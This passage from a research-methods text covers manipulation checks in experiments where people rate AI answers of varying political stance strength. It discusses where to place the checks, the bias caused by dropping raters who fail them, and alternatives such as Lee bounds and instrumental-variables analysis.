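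They think their participants were sincere, largely because both sides expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against them, when partisans would surely prefer to believe that neutral viewers would come round to their view. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a student who wanted to complain about the coverage could also have exaggerated its effect on others. A researcher could similarly ask raters in the voting-age study where someone with no opinion on the voting age would place the answer. If opponents still put level 2 near 4.3, they probably do perceive it as that strong, though opponents who were exaggerating out of loyalty to their side would give the same reply.

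## Whether asking the question changes the scores

After wording the strength check, the researcher in the voting-age study must decide where to put it in the questionnaire. Asking it before the quality score may change how raters judge the answer, while asking it afterwards may lead them to base their reply on the score they have just given. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from experiments on moods, memory and puzzles, and the most striking results concern an effect that may not exist.

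### Four places to put the check

| Placement | How the check could change the score | How the score could change the check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the score | Raters look for one-sidedness, or decide that the study is about bias, before they judge quality | It can't, though raters may already have formed an opinion of the answer |
| On the same page | Raters may read the check first, or go back and change the score | Raters may make the two replies agree |
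| Just after the score, on a new page | It can't, if raters read only one answer and can't go back | Raters may infer from a low score that the answer was extreme |
| At the end of the study | It can't, under the same conditions | The same inference, and raters have had longer to forget the answer |

A rater who gives the level 2 answer 3 out of 7 may not remember exactly how far it went toward one side. When asked, she may infer from her low score that it took a strong stance, and rate that stance 8 out of 10. Hauser and colleagues describe a similar inference in people who have just punished someone in an experiment and conclude that they must have been angry.

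This inference does little harm to the averages. Suppose raters add half a point of perceived strength for every point they take off the quality score. If level 4 scores 0.6 points lower than level 0 on quality, the inference adds only 0.3 points to a difference of about 7 in perceived strength. If all five levels get the same average quality score, which is when the researcher most needs the check, the inference adds nothing to the differences in perceived strength.

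This distorts comparisons between individual raters more. If two people read the same answer and scored it 2 and 6, their ratings of perceived strength would differ by 2 points for this reason alone, which would bias a mediation analysis.

When the manipulation check and the rating are on the same page, the researcher doesn't know which one a rater considered first. Wu and colleagues put their question about the AI's side on the same page as the belief rating, and the answers matched participants' changes of mind suspiciously well. Putting the questions on separate pages and disabling the "back" button would at least control the order.

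Moving the check from just after the score to the end of the study gains nothing if quality is the only outcome. Moving it helps if the study also measures another outcome, such as whether raters would use the AI again, because the check can then follow that question too. Showing the answer again could help raters who have forgotten it, but they may read it more carefully the second time, and the check is supposed to measure what they noticed the first time.

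### When each rater scores several answers

A strength check placed after a score cannot affect that score, but it can affect later ones. Suppose each of the thousand raters scores five answers, with a check after every score. Only each rater's first score is free of influence from the checks. The other 4,000 of the 5,000 scores come from people who already know that the researcher is interested in stance strength.

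In many studies of AI answers, participants rate one answer before they see the next. Stray and colleagues' participants had already judged the first answer for bias and fairness when they reached the second. Yu and Rau's participants rated both sycophancy and trust for each response in a series.

Asking about strength only once, after the final score, keeps the question from affecting the scores. If the researcher randomizes the order of the answers, each level comes last for about 200 raters, so the check yields as many replies per level as in the original design. Those raters have just read four other answers, which may make a moderate answer seem milder or stronger than it would on its own. This matters less because most of the scores also come from people who have read other answers.

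To test whether the check changes the scores, a researcher needs a randomly chosen group of raters who score the same series of answers without any checks. Comparing first scores with later ones mixes the effect of the check with the effects of tiredness, practice and the habit of judging each answer against the previous one.

### An effect that depended on the question

The most dramatic evidence of reactivity comes from research on how the ease of remembering affects people's judgments. In a 1991 experiment, participants listed either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had been assertive, then rated their own assertiveness. Those who listed 12 rated themselves as less assertive. The usual explanation for this "ease-of-retrieval effect" is that finding 12 examples is hard, and people take the difficulty as a sign that they can't be very assertive.

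Experimenters often check the manipulation by asking participants how easy it was to list the examples. Ulrich Kühnen published four experiments in 2010 in which this question came either before or after the main judgement. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) gives the results as correlations, each based on between 24 and 46 people. A positive correlation means that people who listed few examples gave a higher judgement than people who listed many, as the theory predicts, and a negative correlation means the reverse.

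| What participants judged | Ease question first | Ease question second |
|---|---|---|
| How often they cycled | .57 | −.52 |
| Their own assertiveness | .18 | −.30 |
| A proposed surgery fee | .46 | −.32 |
| Differences between men and women | .26 | −.30 |

The effect appeared only when the check came first, and it reversed when the check came second. On a standard test for comparing two correlations, the difference between the placements is significant in three of the experiments and just short of significance in the one on assertiveness. Kühnen suggested that participants infer from the question what the researcher expects. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the question makes people consciously label the task as easy or difficult, and that this label causes the effect.

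Either explanation could apply to stance strength. A rater who has just rated an answer's one-sidedness "9 out of 10" has a label for it that she might not have come up with herself. But the ease question did not affect everybody the same way. The cycling experiment also included a condition in which accuracy mattered more, and there the correlation was negative in both orders (−.35 and −.30).

Weingarten and Hutchinson looked for the same pattern in the rest of the literature, using 582 results from 142 papers. They focused on judgements closely related to the examples people had listed. Among studies that tried to reproduce the original effect, the average correlation was .245 when the ease question came first (73 results) and .255 when it came afterwards or was not asked (225 results).

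That comparison leaves out the evidence most favourable to Kühnen. Weingarten and Hutchinson separately analysed the conditions in which experimenters expected the effect to weaken or reverse, and they put Kühnen's check-second results in that group. When they combined both groups, placement still made almost no difference (.114 with the question first and .124 otherwise). For judgements less closely related to the examples, the averages were .320 and .242, a gap in the direction Kühnen would predict, but not a significant one.

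This comparison is weaker evidence than Kühnen's experiments because the studies were not randomly assigned a placement for the ease question. Researchers who ask about ease first may differ from the others in their topics or procedures, and those differences could hide an effect of the question. Even so, if asking first usually turned a negative correlation into a positive one, several hundred results should have shown some sign of it.

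Researchers also disagree about whether the ease-of-retrieval effect is real. Weingarten and Hutchinson estimate that publication bias, the tendency of significant results to get published more often than null ones, inflated it by at most about a third. A 2021 Replication Index blog post, *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, argues that publication bias can explain all of it. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, by Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, reports two preregistered experiments with 392 people. They made recall feel easier or harder but found no evidence that this changed how much participants liked the things they were judging.

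Yeager and Krosnick's studies, among the largest in Weingarten and Hutchinson's database, bear on Kühnen's claim more directly. They repeated the assertiveness task with the ease question after the judgement, and found correlations between −.02 and .07 in four groups of 373 to 674 people. These results fit Kühnen's view that there is no ordinary ease-of-retrieval effect when the question comes second, but not the reversals of −.30 or more in his small samples. This suggests that he overestimated how much the question changes. His experiments make it plausible that a check can create an effect, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its likely size.

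### Questions that weaken an effect

A check can also remove an effect. According to Hauser and colleagues, Keltner, Locke and Audrain found in 1993 that making people sad lowered their satisfaction with life in general, but not if they first described their feelings. Their explanation is that describing the sadness led people to connect it to what the experimenters had just done, so they no longer treated it as information about their lives.

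Something similar could happen to a rater who dislikes the level 4 answer without quite knowing why. If the strength check comes first, she may realize that the answer's one-sidedness annoyed her, decide that this has nothing to do with quality, and score the answer higher than she otherwise would have. So the researcher can't assume that a check always exaggerates the effect of stance strength.

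### Attention checks and factual checks

The evidence on attention checks is also mixed, but more informative. In 2015 Hauser and Schwarz gave people a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. One asked how long 100 machines would need to make 100 widgets if five machines need five minutes to make five. The answer is 5 minutes, though many people are tempted to say 100. Participants did better on the puzzles if they had first answered the trick attention question about sports. In a second experiment, answering the trick question first also improved reasoning about probabilities. Answering it had apparently led people to look for a catch.

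In *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016) tested whether the same is true of ordinary surveys. They put the trick question either first or last in two online surveys, of 798 and 397 people, and analysed the replies of the roughly 93% who passed it. The surveys included questions on which small changes to the questionnaire are well known to affect replies. For instance, people were more likely to say that the government should provide adequate housing when that option was listed first (49%) than second (36%). Most of these effects appeared as expected, and none changed significantly when the trick question came first.

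If people who saw the trick question first differed by 0.3 standard deviations from people who saw it last, the study had a 98% chance of detecting the difference in the first survey and an 82% chance in the second. Those figures apply to simple comparisons, such as how often each group replied "don't know". The study was much less likely to detect a change in the size of another effect. By the calculation used for the four-group test below, the first survey could reliably detect only a change of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, and the second only one of about 0.6 or larger. The surveys therefore make a large influence unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

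In one study, participants gave their opinion of a "Data Sharing Act" that does not exist. Among those asked about the act last, 46.5% favoured it if the preceding question concerned Google giving users control over their data, compared with 9.1% if it concerned the government's mass collection of private emails. People had no other way to work out what the act was, so they relied on the previous question. A strength check that asks about one-sidedness could similarly lead raters to take "quality" to mean balance, though they already have some idea what "quality" means.

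An attention check before the answer is probably less risky than a strength check before the score. It still carries some risk because, as with a puzzle, a rater who is looking for a catch may notice omissions in an AI answer that she would otherwise have skimmed past.

Factual checks raise fewer concerns. When Kane and Barabas repeated published experiments, they placed the factual check immediately before or immediately after the outcome question. They found little evidence that asking the check first distorted the treatment effects. They also found no evidence that people answered it less accurately when it came second, so they recommend placing it after the outcome question.

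This is the most relevant comparison of placements for the side question, "Which did the answer favour?" It is less reassuring about the strength check, because asking a rater to name the side reminds her of something she has probably noticed, whereas asking how far the answer went makes her evaluate it in a way she may not have done before. Still, if a factual check works just as well when asked second, it should also come after the score.

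### Warning people that an AI is biased

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, tested how having political bias in mind affects people as they use an AI system. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to change each participant's mind about one such belief in a short conversation.

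Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to prevent it. The third group read a light partisan warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth group got a stronger version, which added information about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

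| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | – |
| Light partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) |
| Strong partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

In the conversations, participants who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT rather than dismissing it or losing interest, which may be how the warning worked. A rater who suspects bias might similarly look for objections to an answer and then give it a lower score.

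This is only indirect evidence about strength checks. The warnings contained a claim, with reasons, that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party, while a strength check contains no claim. The outcome was also a change of belief, and people may find an answer well written without being persuaded by it.

The general statement about bias is more like a manipulation check, because it raised the subject without accusing ChatGPT of favouring either side. It reduced persuasion by only 0.03 points compared with the blank screen. The standard error was 0.09, so the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 0.2 points, or a sixth of the original effect. Mentioning bias therefore seems to reduce persuasion much less than alleging it does, although a modest effect is still possible.

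The participants also rated ChatGPT's political bias on the scale from strong left-wing to strong right-wing. Among those who saw the blank screen, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both partisan warnings made people in each party more likely to think so, and the gap between the parties was then no longer significant.

A question about bias may remind people of suspicions they already have about the company behind the AI. If more Republicans than Democrats have these suspicions, asking the question before the quality score could lower Republicans' scores more than Democrats', even if both groups read the same answers. The researcher might mistake this for a difference in how the two parties judge AI answers. Asking how far a particular answer went toward one side is less likely to bring up these suspicions, which is another reason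 to prefer that wording.

DiGiuseppe and Robison asked the bias question after measuring belief, so it can't have affected their main result. But it came before the questions about trust in AI and about whether politicians should use AI to gather information. The strong warning lowered trust by 0.10 standard deviations and support for politicians' use of AI by 0.24. Since everyone had just said whether they considered ChatGPT biased, the experiment can't show whether the warning would have had the same effects if they hadn't been asked. Placing the bias question last would have avoided this problem.

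### The four-group test

A researcher can test whether a check changes the scores in a particular study by randomly assigning raters to four groups. Each group reads either the level 0 or the level 4 answer, and either gets the strength check before the score or doesn't. Hauser and colleagues recommend this design, which is adapted from one for testing whether a questionnaire about prejudice changes people's response to a film against prejudice. The averages below are invented.

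| | Level 0 | Level 4 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check before the score | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Check before the score | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

The committed answer scores 0.6 points below the balanced one without the check and 0.9 points below it with the check. The check has therefore increased the effect of stance strength by 0.3 points, and this increase is called the check effect.

The check might also raise or lower all scores by the same amount. If both averages in the second row were 0.3 points lower than those in the first, the drop would still be 0.6, and the researcher's conclusion about stance strength would not change. The researcher can easily detect this kind of shift by comparing everyone who got the check first with everyone who did not, but the check effect that would mislead the researcher is much harder to detect.

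To see why, let *N* be the total number of raters and *σ* the standard deviation of the quality scores within each group. In an ordinary two-group study, half the raters read each answer, and the standard error of the drop is

√(*σ*² ÷ (*N*/2) + *σ*² ÷ (*N*/2)) = 2*σ*/√*N*.

The check effect involves four averages, each based on a quarter of the raters. Its standard error is

√(4 × *σ*² ÷ (*N*/4)) = 4*σ*/√*N*,

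which is twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as many raters, so detecting a check effect as large as the drop itself requires four times the total sample. If the check effect is half as large as the drop, the standard error has to be halved again, and the sample must be sixteen times as large.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

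| What the researcher wants to detect | Size (points) | Total raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| The drop from level 0 to level 4, with no test of the check | 0.6 | 196 |
| A check that reverses the drop | 1.2 | 196 |
| A check that doubles the drop or removes it | 0.6 | 784 |
| A check that changes the drop by half | 0.3 | 3,136 |
| A check that changes the drop by a quarter | 0.15 | 12,544 |

The voting-age study, with its thousand raters, is too small to help much with this question. Only 400 of them read level 0 or level 4, which leaves 100 in each of the four groups. The standard error of the check effect is then 0.3 points, so the study could reliably detect only an effect of 0.84 or more, which is larger than the drop it was designed to measure. Assigning all thousand raters to the two extreme answers would reduce the smallest detectable effect to about 0.53, but the study would then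 provide no data on the levels in between.

A reversal is the only kind of check effect that a small study can find, because it changes the result by twice the size of the original effect. This may help explain why experiments on this subject report such dramatic changes. If many small studies look for check effects and journals mostly publish significant results, readers will hear about effects that reversed or disappeared, but seldom about a check that made an effect a third larger.

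If the sample is too small, an experiment may not settle whether a check changes the results. In one experiment, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which makes the face smile, than while holding it between their lips. A later project involving many laboratories did not find this effect, but it had added a video camera to check that participants held the pen correctly. Other researchers then ran the experiment with and without the camera. Hauser and colleagues report that the effect appeared without the camera but not with it, though the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. Psychologists still disagree about whether the camera removed the effect.

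A non-significant check effect is also weak evidence that the check is harmless. Suppose the researcher considers any effect smaller than 0.3 points unimportant and estimates an effect of exactly zero. With 784 raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, which includes effects that matter. With 3,136 raters, it runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, so the researcher can reasonably treat the check as harmless.

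When each rater reads only one answer, varying whether the check comes before or after the score is better than leaving out the check for half the raters. A check that follows the score can't have influenced it, so raters who get the check second can serve as the comparison group, and every rater still reports perceived strength. Comparing the two orders also shows whether giving a score first changes the replies to the check. If perceived strength rises by 7 points from level 0 to level 4 when the check comes first and by 7.1 when it comes second, there is little sign that raters inferred the answer's strength from their own scores.

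The question about the rater's own position on the voting age may also cause reactivity, and it has to come before the AI's answer. Raters who have just said they oppose votes at 16 may judge level 4 more harshly than they otherwise would. A researcher who can contact the same people twice could ask for their position in an unrelated survey a week or two earlier. Otherwise, the researcher could run a version of the four-group test in which only half the raters get the position question. This would show whether the question changes the scores, but it would need as many people as the original test.

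A test this large isn't worth running for a single study of stance strength, because researchers can avoid the problem almost entirely by putting the check after the only score, or after the last of several. The test makes more sense for organizations that collect ratings on a large scale and want to ask about strength after every answer. If 7,434 raters, the number Stray and colleagues recruited, each scored a level 0 or level 4 answer, a four-group test could reliably detect a check effect of about 0.2 points, a third of the drop in the example.

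## What to do with raters who fail the check

Suppose 150 of the thousand raters in the voting-age study say the answer they read favoured keeping the voting age at 18. None of the five answers took that side, so these raters misread, forgot or guessed. The researcher has to decide whether to keep their quality scores.

The argument for dropping raters who fail the check is that the study is about how people react to a stance, and these raters did not notice it. Their scores also dilute any difference between levels of stance strength. *To be or not to be in the sample?* (2020), an article on accounting experiments, notes that some methodologists recommend removing people who fail because this increases statistical power, while others warn that it endangers the randomization.

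Many researchers remove raters who fail the check. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped people for failing a check given after the treatment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that about a quarter dropped or selected cases based on a variable measured after the treatment. Both papers advise against this.

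### How dropping raters undoes the randomization

Random assignment makes the raters who read level 0 similar, on average, to those who read level 4. But whether a rater passes the check depends on both the rater and the text, so the raters who pass after reading level 0 may differ from those who pass after reading level 4.

Suppose stance strength has no effect on quality scores, and there are four equally common types of rater. To pass, a rater must rate level 0 as low in strength or level 4 as high.

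| Type of rater | Quality score for either answer | Passes after level 0? | Passes after level 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter who finds level 4 mild | 6 | Yes | No |
| Supporter who sees both answers as intended | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent who sees both answers as intended | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent who finds level 0 one-sided | 4 | No | Yes |

In the full sample both answers average 5, which correctly shows no effect. Among passers, level 0 averages 5.3 (two supporters for every opponent) and level 4 averages 4.7 (two opponents for every supporter). Excluding the raters who failed therefore creates a spurious drop of 0.7 points. The researcher can't see the mistake in the data, because each rater reads only one answer, so the data contain only one of the last two columns for each rater.

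Equal failure rates don't make exclusion safe, as this example shows with a quarter of the raters failing at each level. Aronow and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they repeated a survey experiment about a nuclear strike. Participants in two of its conditions failed the check at similar rates (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first condition and 63.7% in the second.

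Comparing the passers' age, sex and party across conditions can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, since the groups may still differ in unmeasured ways. Montgomery and colleagues add that a non-significant difference isn't evidence that the groups are the same.

They also ran an experiment that shows how badly sorting participants by their perceptions can distort a result. About 1,200 Americans read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. For half of them, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants said on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, then placed her on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

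| Participants included | Effect of mentioning Trump on support for the judge |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.21 |
| Those who placed her within one point of themselves | +0.26 |
| Those who placed her further away | −0.46 |

The sample leaned Democratic, so the negative effect for everyone is unsurprising. The effect in the second row was positive because mentioning Trump made Eid seem more conservative. This changed the group who felt close to her from mostly moderates to more conservative people, who were more inclined to support a judge Trump had picked.

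### When the check picks up prior beliefs

*How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (Varaine, 2022) is the most direct warning for stance research. Participants read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then said which of the two it had depicted. Their answers partly reflected what they had already believed about the economy, even though the question seemed factual, with an obvious right answer.

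People who were pessimistic about the economy were more likely to pass the check after reading the story about decline, and optimists were more likely to pass after the story about prosperity. Dropping everyone who failed therefore left more pessimists in the decline group and more optimists in the prosperity group. Varaine found that the remaining data supported a hypothesis that was probably false, because the comparison now mixed the effect of the story with the effect of participants' prior beliefs.

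Guessing can have the same result in the voting-age study. A rater who skims the answer but assumes that AI systems lean left might reply that it favoured lowering the voting age. She passes if she got level 4 and fails if she got level 0. If people who make this assumption also tend to give AI answers low scores, dropping the raters who fail removes more low scores from level 0 than from level 4, and level 4 looks worse than it should. Assimilation and contrast produce a similar pattern among raters who read the whole answer.

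### A chatbot that disagreed politely

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study failed the check at a much higher rate than in most studies. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it briefly with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a member of either the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Participants rated their feelings toward each party from 0 to 100, and the gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversation.

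Right after the conversation, participants said whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or mostly disagreed with them. Overall, 73% gave the answer that matched their assigned condition. The effects below are changes in affective polarization relative to the condition in which a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Passed the check | Effect on everyone | Effect among passers |
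|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, agreed | 96.5% | – | – |
| Own party, disagreed | 53.6% | −3.12 | −3.09 |
| Other party, agreed | 81.5% | −5.29 | −6.15 |
| Other party, disagreed | 62.8% | −3.02 | −1.81 |

The other-party chatbot that disagreed had a clearly significant effect in the full sample but not among raters who passed the check (p = .068). Kim and colleagues think this may be because the chatbot was instructed to stay civil. Its civility may have made the disagreement less obvious, and may itself have caused some of the fall in polarization. They treat this effect with caution.

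They also say that the effects were larger among raters who passed the check, and conclude that the full-sample estimates are conservative. Only one of the three effects in the table was larger among passers. But so was the difference that matters most to their theory, between the two chatbots that defied party expectations (own party disagreeing, other party agreeing) and the two that confirmed them. The published averages imply that this difference was 2.7 points in the full sample and about 3.7 among passers.

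The growth may come from selection instead of clearer perception. Some people probably warm to the other party more easily than others, and they may also hear agreement more readily in what its members say. When the other-party chatbot disagreed, these people would fail the check, so dropping them would remove the people whose polarization fell most. When it agreed, the people who failed would be those least willing to hear common ground, and dropping them would make the effect look larger. Both changes appear in the table.

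The effect on all raters is roughly a weighted average of the effects on those who passed the check and those who failed, so we can use the published figures to estimate the effect on those who failed. These estimates are in italics, and each is uncertain by 2 or 3 points.

| Chatbot | Thought it agreed | Thought it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | *−3.2* | −3.1 |
| Other party, agreed | −6.1 | *−1.5* |
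| Other party, disagreed | *−5.1* | −1.8 |

With an other-party chatbot, polarization fell by 5 or 6 points among people who thought it had agreed with them and by less than 2 among people who thought it had disagreed, regardless of what it had actually done. Perceived agreement may have reduced polarization, but selection could explain the result equally well. It is also possible that people who came away feeling warmer decided that the chatbot must have agreed with them. Adjusting for how warm people felt beforehand would not settle the question, because two people who start out equally cold may differ in how ready they are to warm up.

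The experiment establishes that the other-party chatbot reduced polarization by about 2.3 points more when it agreed than when it disagreed (5.29 − 3.02), because random assignment created those two groups. The 4.3-point gap among those who passed the check includes an unknown amount of selection bias.

### Bounds for always-passers

Researchers can't observe which raters are always-passers (those who would pass the check in every condition), but they can sometimes calculate the highest and lowest possible values of the effect among them. The usual method comes from *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008), which studied whether a job-training programme raised wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and the programme could affect who had a job. Dropping raters who fail a check creates the same problem, because the condition they were assigned to could affect who passes.

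Take the own-party chatbot that agreed, with a pass rate of 96.5%, and the other-party chatbot that disagreed, with a pass rate of 62.8%.

1. Assume that nobody would pass only with the chatbot that disagreed. Everyone who passed with it would then also have passed with the one that agreed, so all 312 of these people are always-passers.
2. Because of random assignment, always-passers should also make up about 62.8% of the people who talked to the chatbot that agreed.
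3. Since 96.5% of that group passed, always-passers are 62.8 ÷ 96.5, or about 65%, of its passers. The other 35%, about 165 of 471 people, would have failed if they had talked to the other chatbot.
4. Nobody knows which 165 people these are. The researcher therefore removes the 165 most polarized passers from the group and compares the rest with the 312, then puts them back, removes the 165 least polarized and compares again. The effect on always-passers lies between the two results, apart from sampling error.

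Other AI researchers use the same calculation for participants who quit before the end. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) calls people who would stay in any condition "always-responders" and trims the group that kept more of its participants. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) needed to trim only ten of 155 people and found that the difference in dropout could not by itself reverse either main effect.

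Trimming 165 of 471 ratings widens the bounds much more. Before the conversation, affective polarization had a standard deviation of about 30 points. If the later ratings were similarly spread and roughly bell-shaped, removing the highest or lowest 35% would move the average by about 17 points. The narrow confidence intervals that Kim and colleagues report suggest that their analysis adjusted for earlier ratings, leaving a standard deviation of about 13 points. Even then, the bounds would extend 7 or 8 points either side of −1.81, from about −9 to 6. The data would be compatible with a large fall in polarization among always-passers, a moderate rise, or no change.

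Without the assumption in the first step, the researcher can still calculate the minimum share of always-passers. At most 3.5% of people would fail with the chatbot that agreed and 37.2% with the other. If no one would fail with both, these groups add up to 40.7%, so at least 59.3% of all participants are always-passers. In the worst case, the researcher would have to trim 39% of passers from the group whose chatbot agreed and 6% from the other group. The bounds are not much wider than before, because so few people failed when the chatbot agreed.

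The assumption matters more, and is doubtful, when comparing the two other-party chatbots, which is the cleaner test of agreement because the chatbot's party stays the same. Someone who expects members of the other party to disagree with her may report that the chatbot mostly disagreed, whatever it said. She would pass only with the chatbot that disagreed, which the assumption rules out. But 92 people said that the other-party chatbot had disagreed when it had agreed, and many of them would presumably have said the same of a chatbot that really disagreed. With the assumption, the researcher would trim 23% of passers from the group whose chatbot agreed. Without it, she might have to trim as many as 46% from that group and 30% from the other, and always-passers might be as few as 44% of participants.

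*Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that Lee's assumption fails for the training programme as a whole, and develops bounds that need it to hold only within groups of people who share background characteristics, which may be more realistic. In the voting-age study, opponents might find level 4 easier to judge correctly than level 0, while supporters might find the reverse. A researcher who had asked for raters' positions beforehand could trim ratings of level 4 among opponents and of level 0 among supporters. The method still assumes that nobody goes against their own group's pattern.

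### Keeping everyone in the analysis

The simplest alternative is to estimate the effect from all raters, including those who failed the check, as both Aronow and colleagues and Montgomery and colleagues recommend. A developer whose training data come from ordinary raters usually needs this estimate, because those raters will misread answers too.

The full-sample estimate less directly measures how perceiving a strong stance affects scores. Researchers often call it a cautious guess at that effect, reasoning that inattentive raters only dilute it. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* argues that this requires fairly stringent assumptions and that the estimate can also be too large. For example, if perceived strength lowers the score by 0.4 points and rudeness lowers it by another 0.2, the full-sample drop of 0.6 exaggerates the effect of strength.

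*Post-treatment problems* (2025) proposes another target, which here would be the effect on raters who would recognize level 4 as strong if they read it. Unlike always-passers, they only have to pass on one version. Suppose 80% of raters are in this group and the full-sample drop is 0.6 points. If level 4 makes no difference to the other 20%, the drop among those who would recognize it is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If it lowers the others' scores by 0.3 points, perhaps because they dislike the missing arguments, the drop in the first group is 0.68. The researcher can report the result for each effect on the others that seems plausible.

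The 80% is uncertain because checks contain errors. Some raters who understood an answer click the wrong option, and some who didn't understand it pass by luck. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, show how to correct for this with three checks. If raters' errors on the three questions are unrelated, their replies can be correlated only because some raters understood the answer and others didn't. The researcher can then use the correlations to calculate how accurate each question is and, from that, the share of raters who understood.

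Nakamura and Imai applied the method to an experiment in which Americans read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. Only 65.6% got all three right at the first attempt, but Nakamura and Imai estimate that 83.6% understood the tips. Among those people, the tips increased the difference in perceived accuracy between true and false headlines by 0.17 points on a four-point scale. Dividing the full-sample effect by 65.6% instead would have given about 0.22, which is too large if their assumptions hold.

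Those assumptions are hard to meet for stance strength. A rater's opinion of votes at 16 could distort her replies to all three checks in the same direction, which would make the errors related. The method allows for this if the researcher asked for her opinion beforehand, but not if the common cause was not measured, such as general suspicion of AI. The method also assumes that the text has no average effect on people who didn't take it in.

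### Checking attention before the first answer

Researchers can safely drop raters who fail a check before the first answer. The five answers can't affect a check that raters have already completed, so the remaining raters are still comparable across levels, though the results apply only to people attentive enough to pass. Dropping raters who fail a later attention check, as Yu and Rau did, is riskier if what raters read can affect whether they pass.

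A trick question is a rather crude measure of attention, since passing one correlates only moderately with passing another. In *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias*, Kane, Velez and Barabas suggest a task more like the experiment, in which everyone first reads the same short passage about a different policy and answers factual questions about it. In their replications of several experiments, people who did well on these questions showed stronger treatment effects, and including the task did not significantly change the effects.

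The researcher studying the voting age could begin with an AI answer about library opening hours and ask raters which side it took. They could then compare the effect of stance strength between raters who got this right and raters who got it wrong. This would be more informative than dropping the second group, and still valid because everyone read the same passage. The early check can identify careless raters, but it may not predict who will see the strength of the voting-age answer as the researcher intended. A careful reader who opposes votes at 16 may still find level 2 extreme.

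Another option is to have every rater score all five levels, each on a different issue and in random order. The researcher could then see who passes at all five levels and drop whole people instead of single replies, so the same people would remain at every level. The drawback is that raters will compare each answer with the ones before it.

### Perceived strength as a dose

Instrumental-variables analysis does not require a pass mark, because it treats perceived strength as a quantity that random assignment raises or lowers. Every rater stays in their assigned group, and the analysis divides the drop in quality score by the rise in perceived strength.

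Montgomery and colleagues recommend this method when people don't receive their assigned treatment. Aronow and colleagues are more cautious, because neither the data nor random assignment can guarantee that the text affects the outcome only through what the check measures.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) uses the method with pass rates instead of a dose. People in the United States and Britain read about a political campaign that contacted voters through either an AI system or humans. At the end of the survey, 95% of Americans in the AI condition remembered the source correctly, but only 65% of those in the human condition did. The researchers used random assignment as an instrument for what people reported, and counted "not sure / can't remember" as a failure. They concluded that their main results did not depend on people who failed the checks. But someone who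 forgot a detail by the end of a long survey may still have reacted to it when answering earlier questions. Treating her as if she never received the message makes the estimated effect on everyone else too large.

A more basic difficulty with stance strength is that a rater may rate level 4 lower because it seems thin, without seeing it as strongly committed. If half of the 0.6-point drop comes from thinness, the method overestimates the effect of each point of perceived strength by a factor of two. A more accurate strength check would not help. In simulations by Nakamura and Imai, the method remained badly biased even when the checks were almost perfect, because the treatment also affected the outcome in another way.

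The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives weak evidence that this happens in practice. Among people whose own-party chatbot disagreed, polarization seems to have fallen about as much in those who thought it had agreed (−3.2) as in those who noticed the disagreement (−3.1). If the chatbot's stance affected polarization only through what people reported in the check, the first group should have resembled people whose own-party chatbot actually agreed. Selection could also explain this result, since the people who missed the disagreement were not a random group.

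A ladder of strength levels lets the researcher partly test whether only perceived strength affects the score. If so, and if each point of perceived strength matters equally, the score should change by the same amount per point at every step. Suppose perceived strength rises by 2 points both from level 0 to level 1 and from level 3 to level 4, but the score falls by 0.1 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Either raters mind strength more at the top of the scale, or something else about level 4 lowers its score. The test fails when raters can hardly tell two levels apart, because the researcher is then dividing by a difference in perceived strength close to zero.

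### What failing means on a five-level ladder

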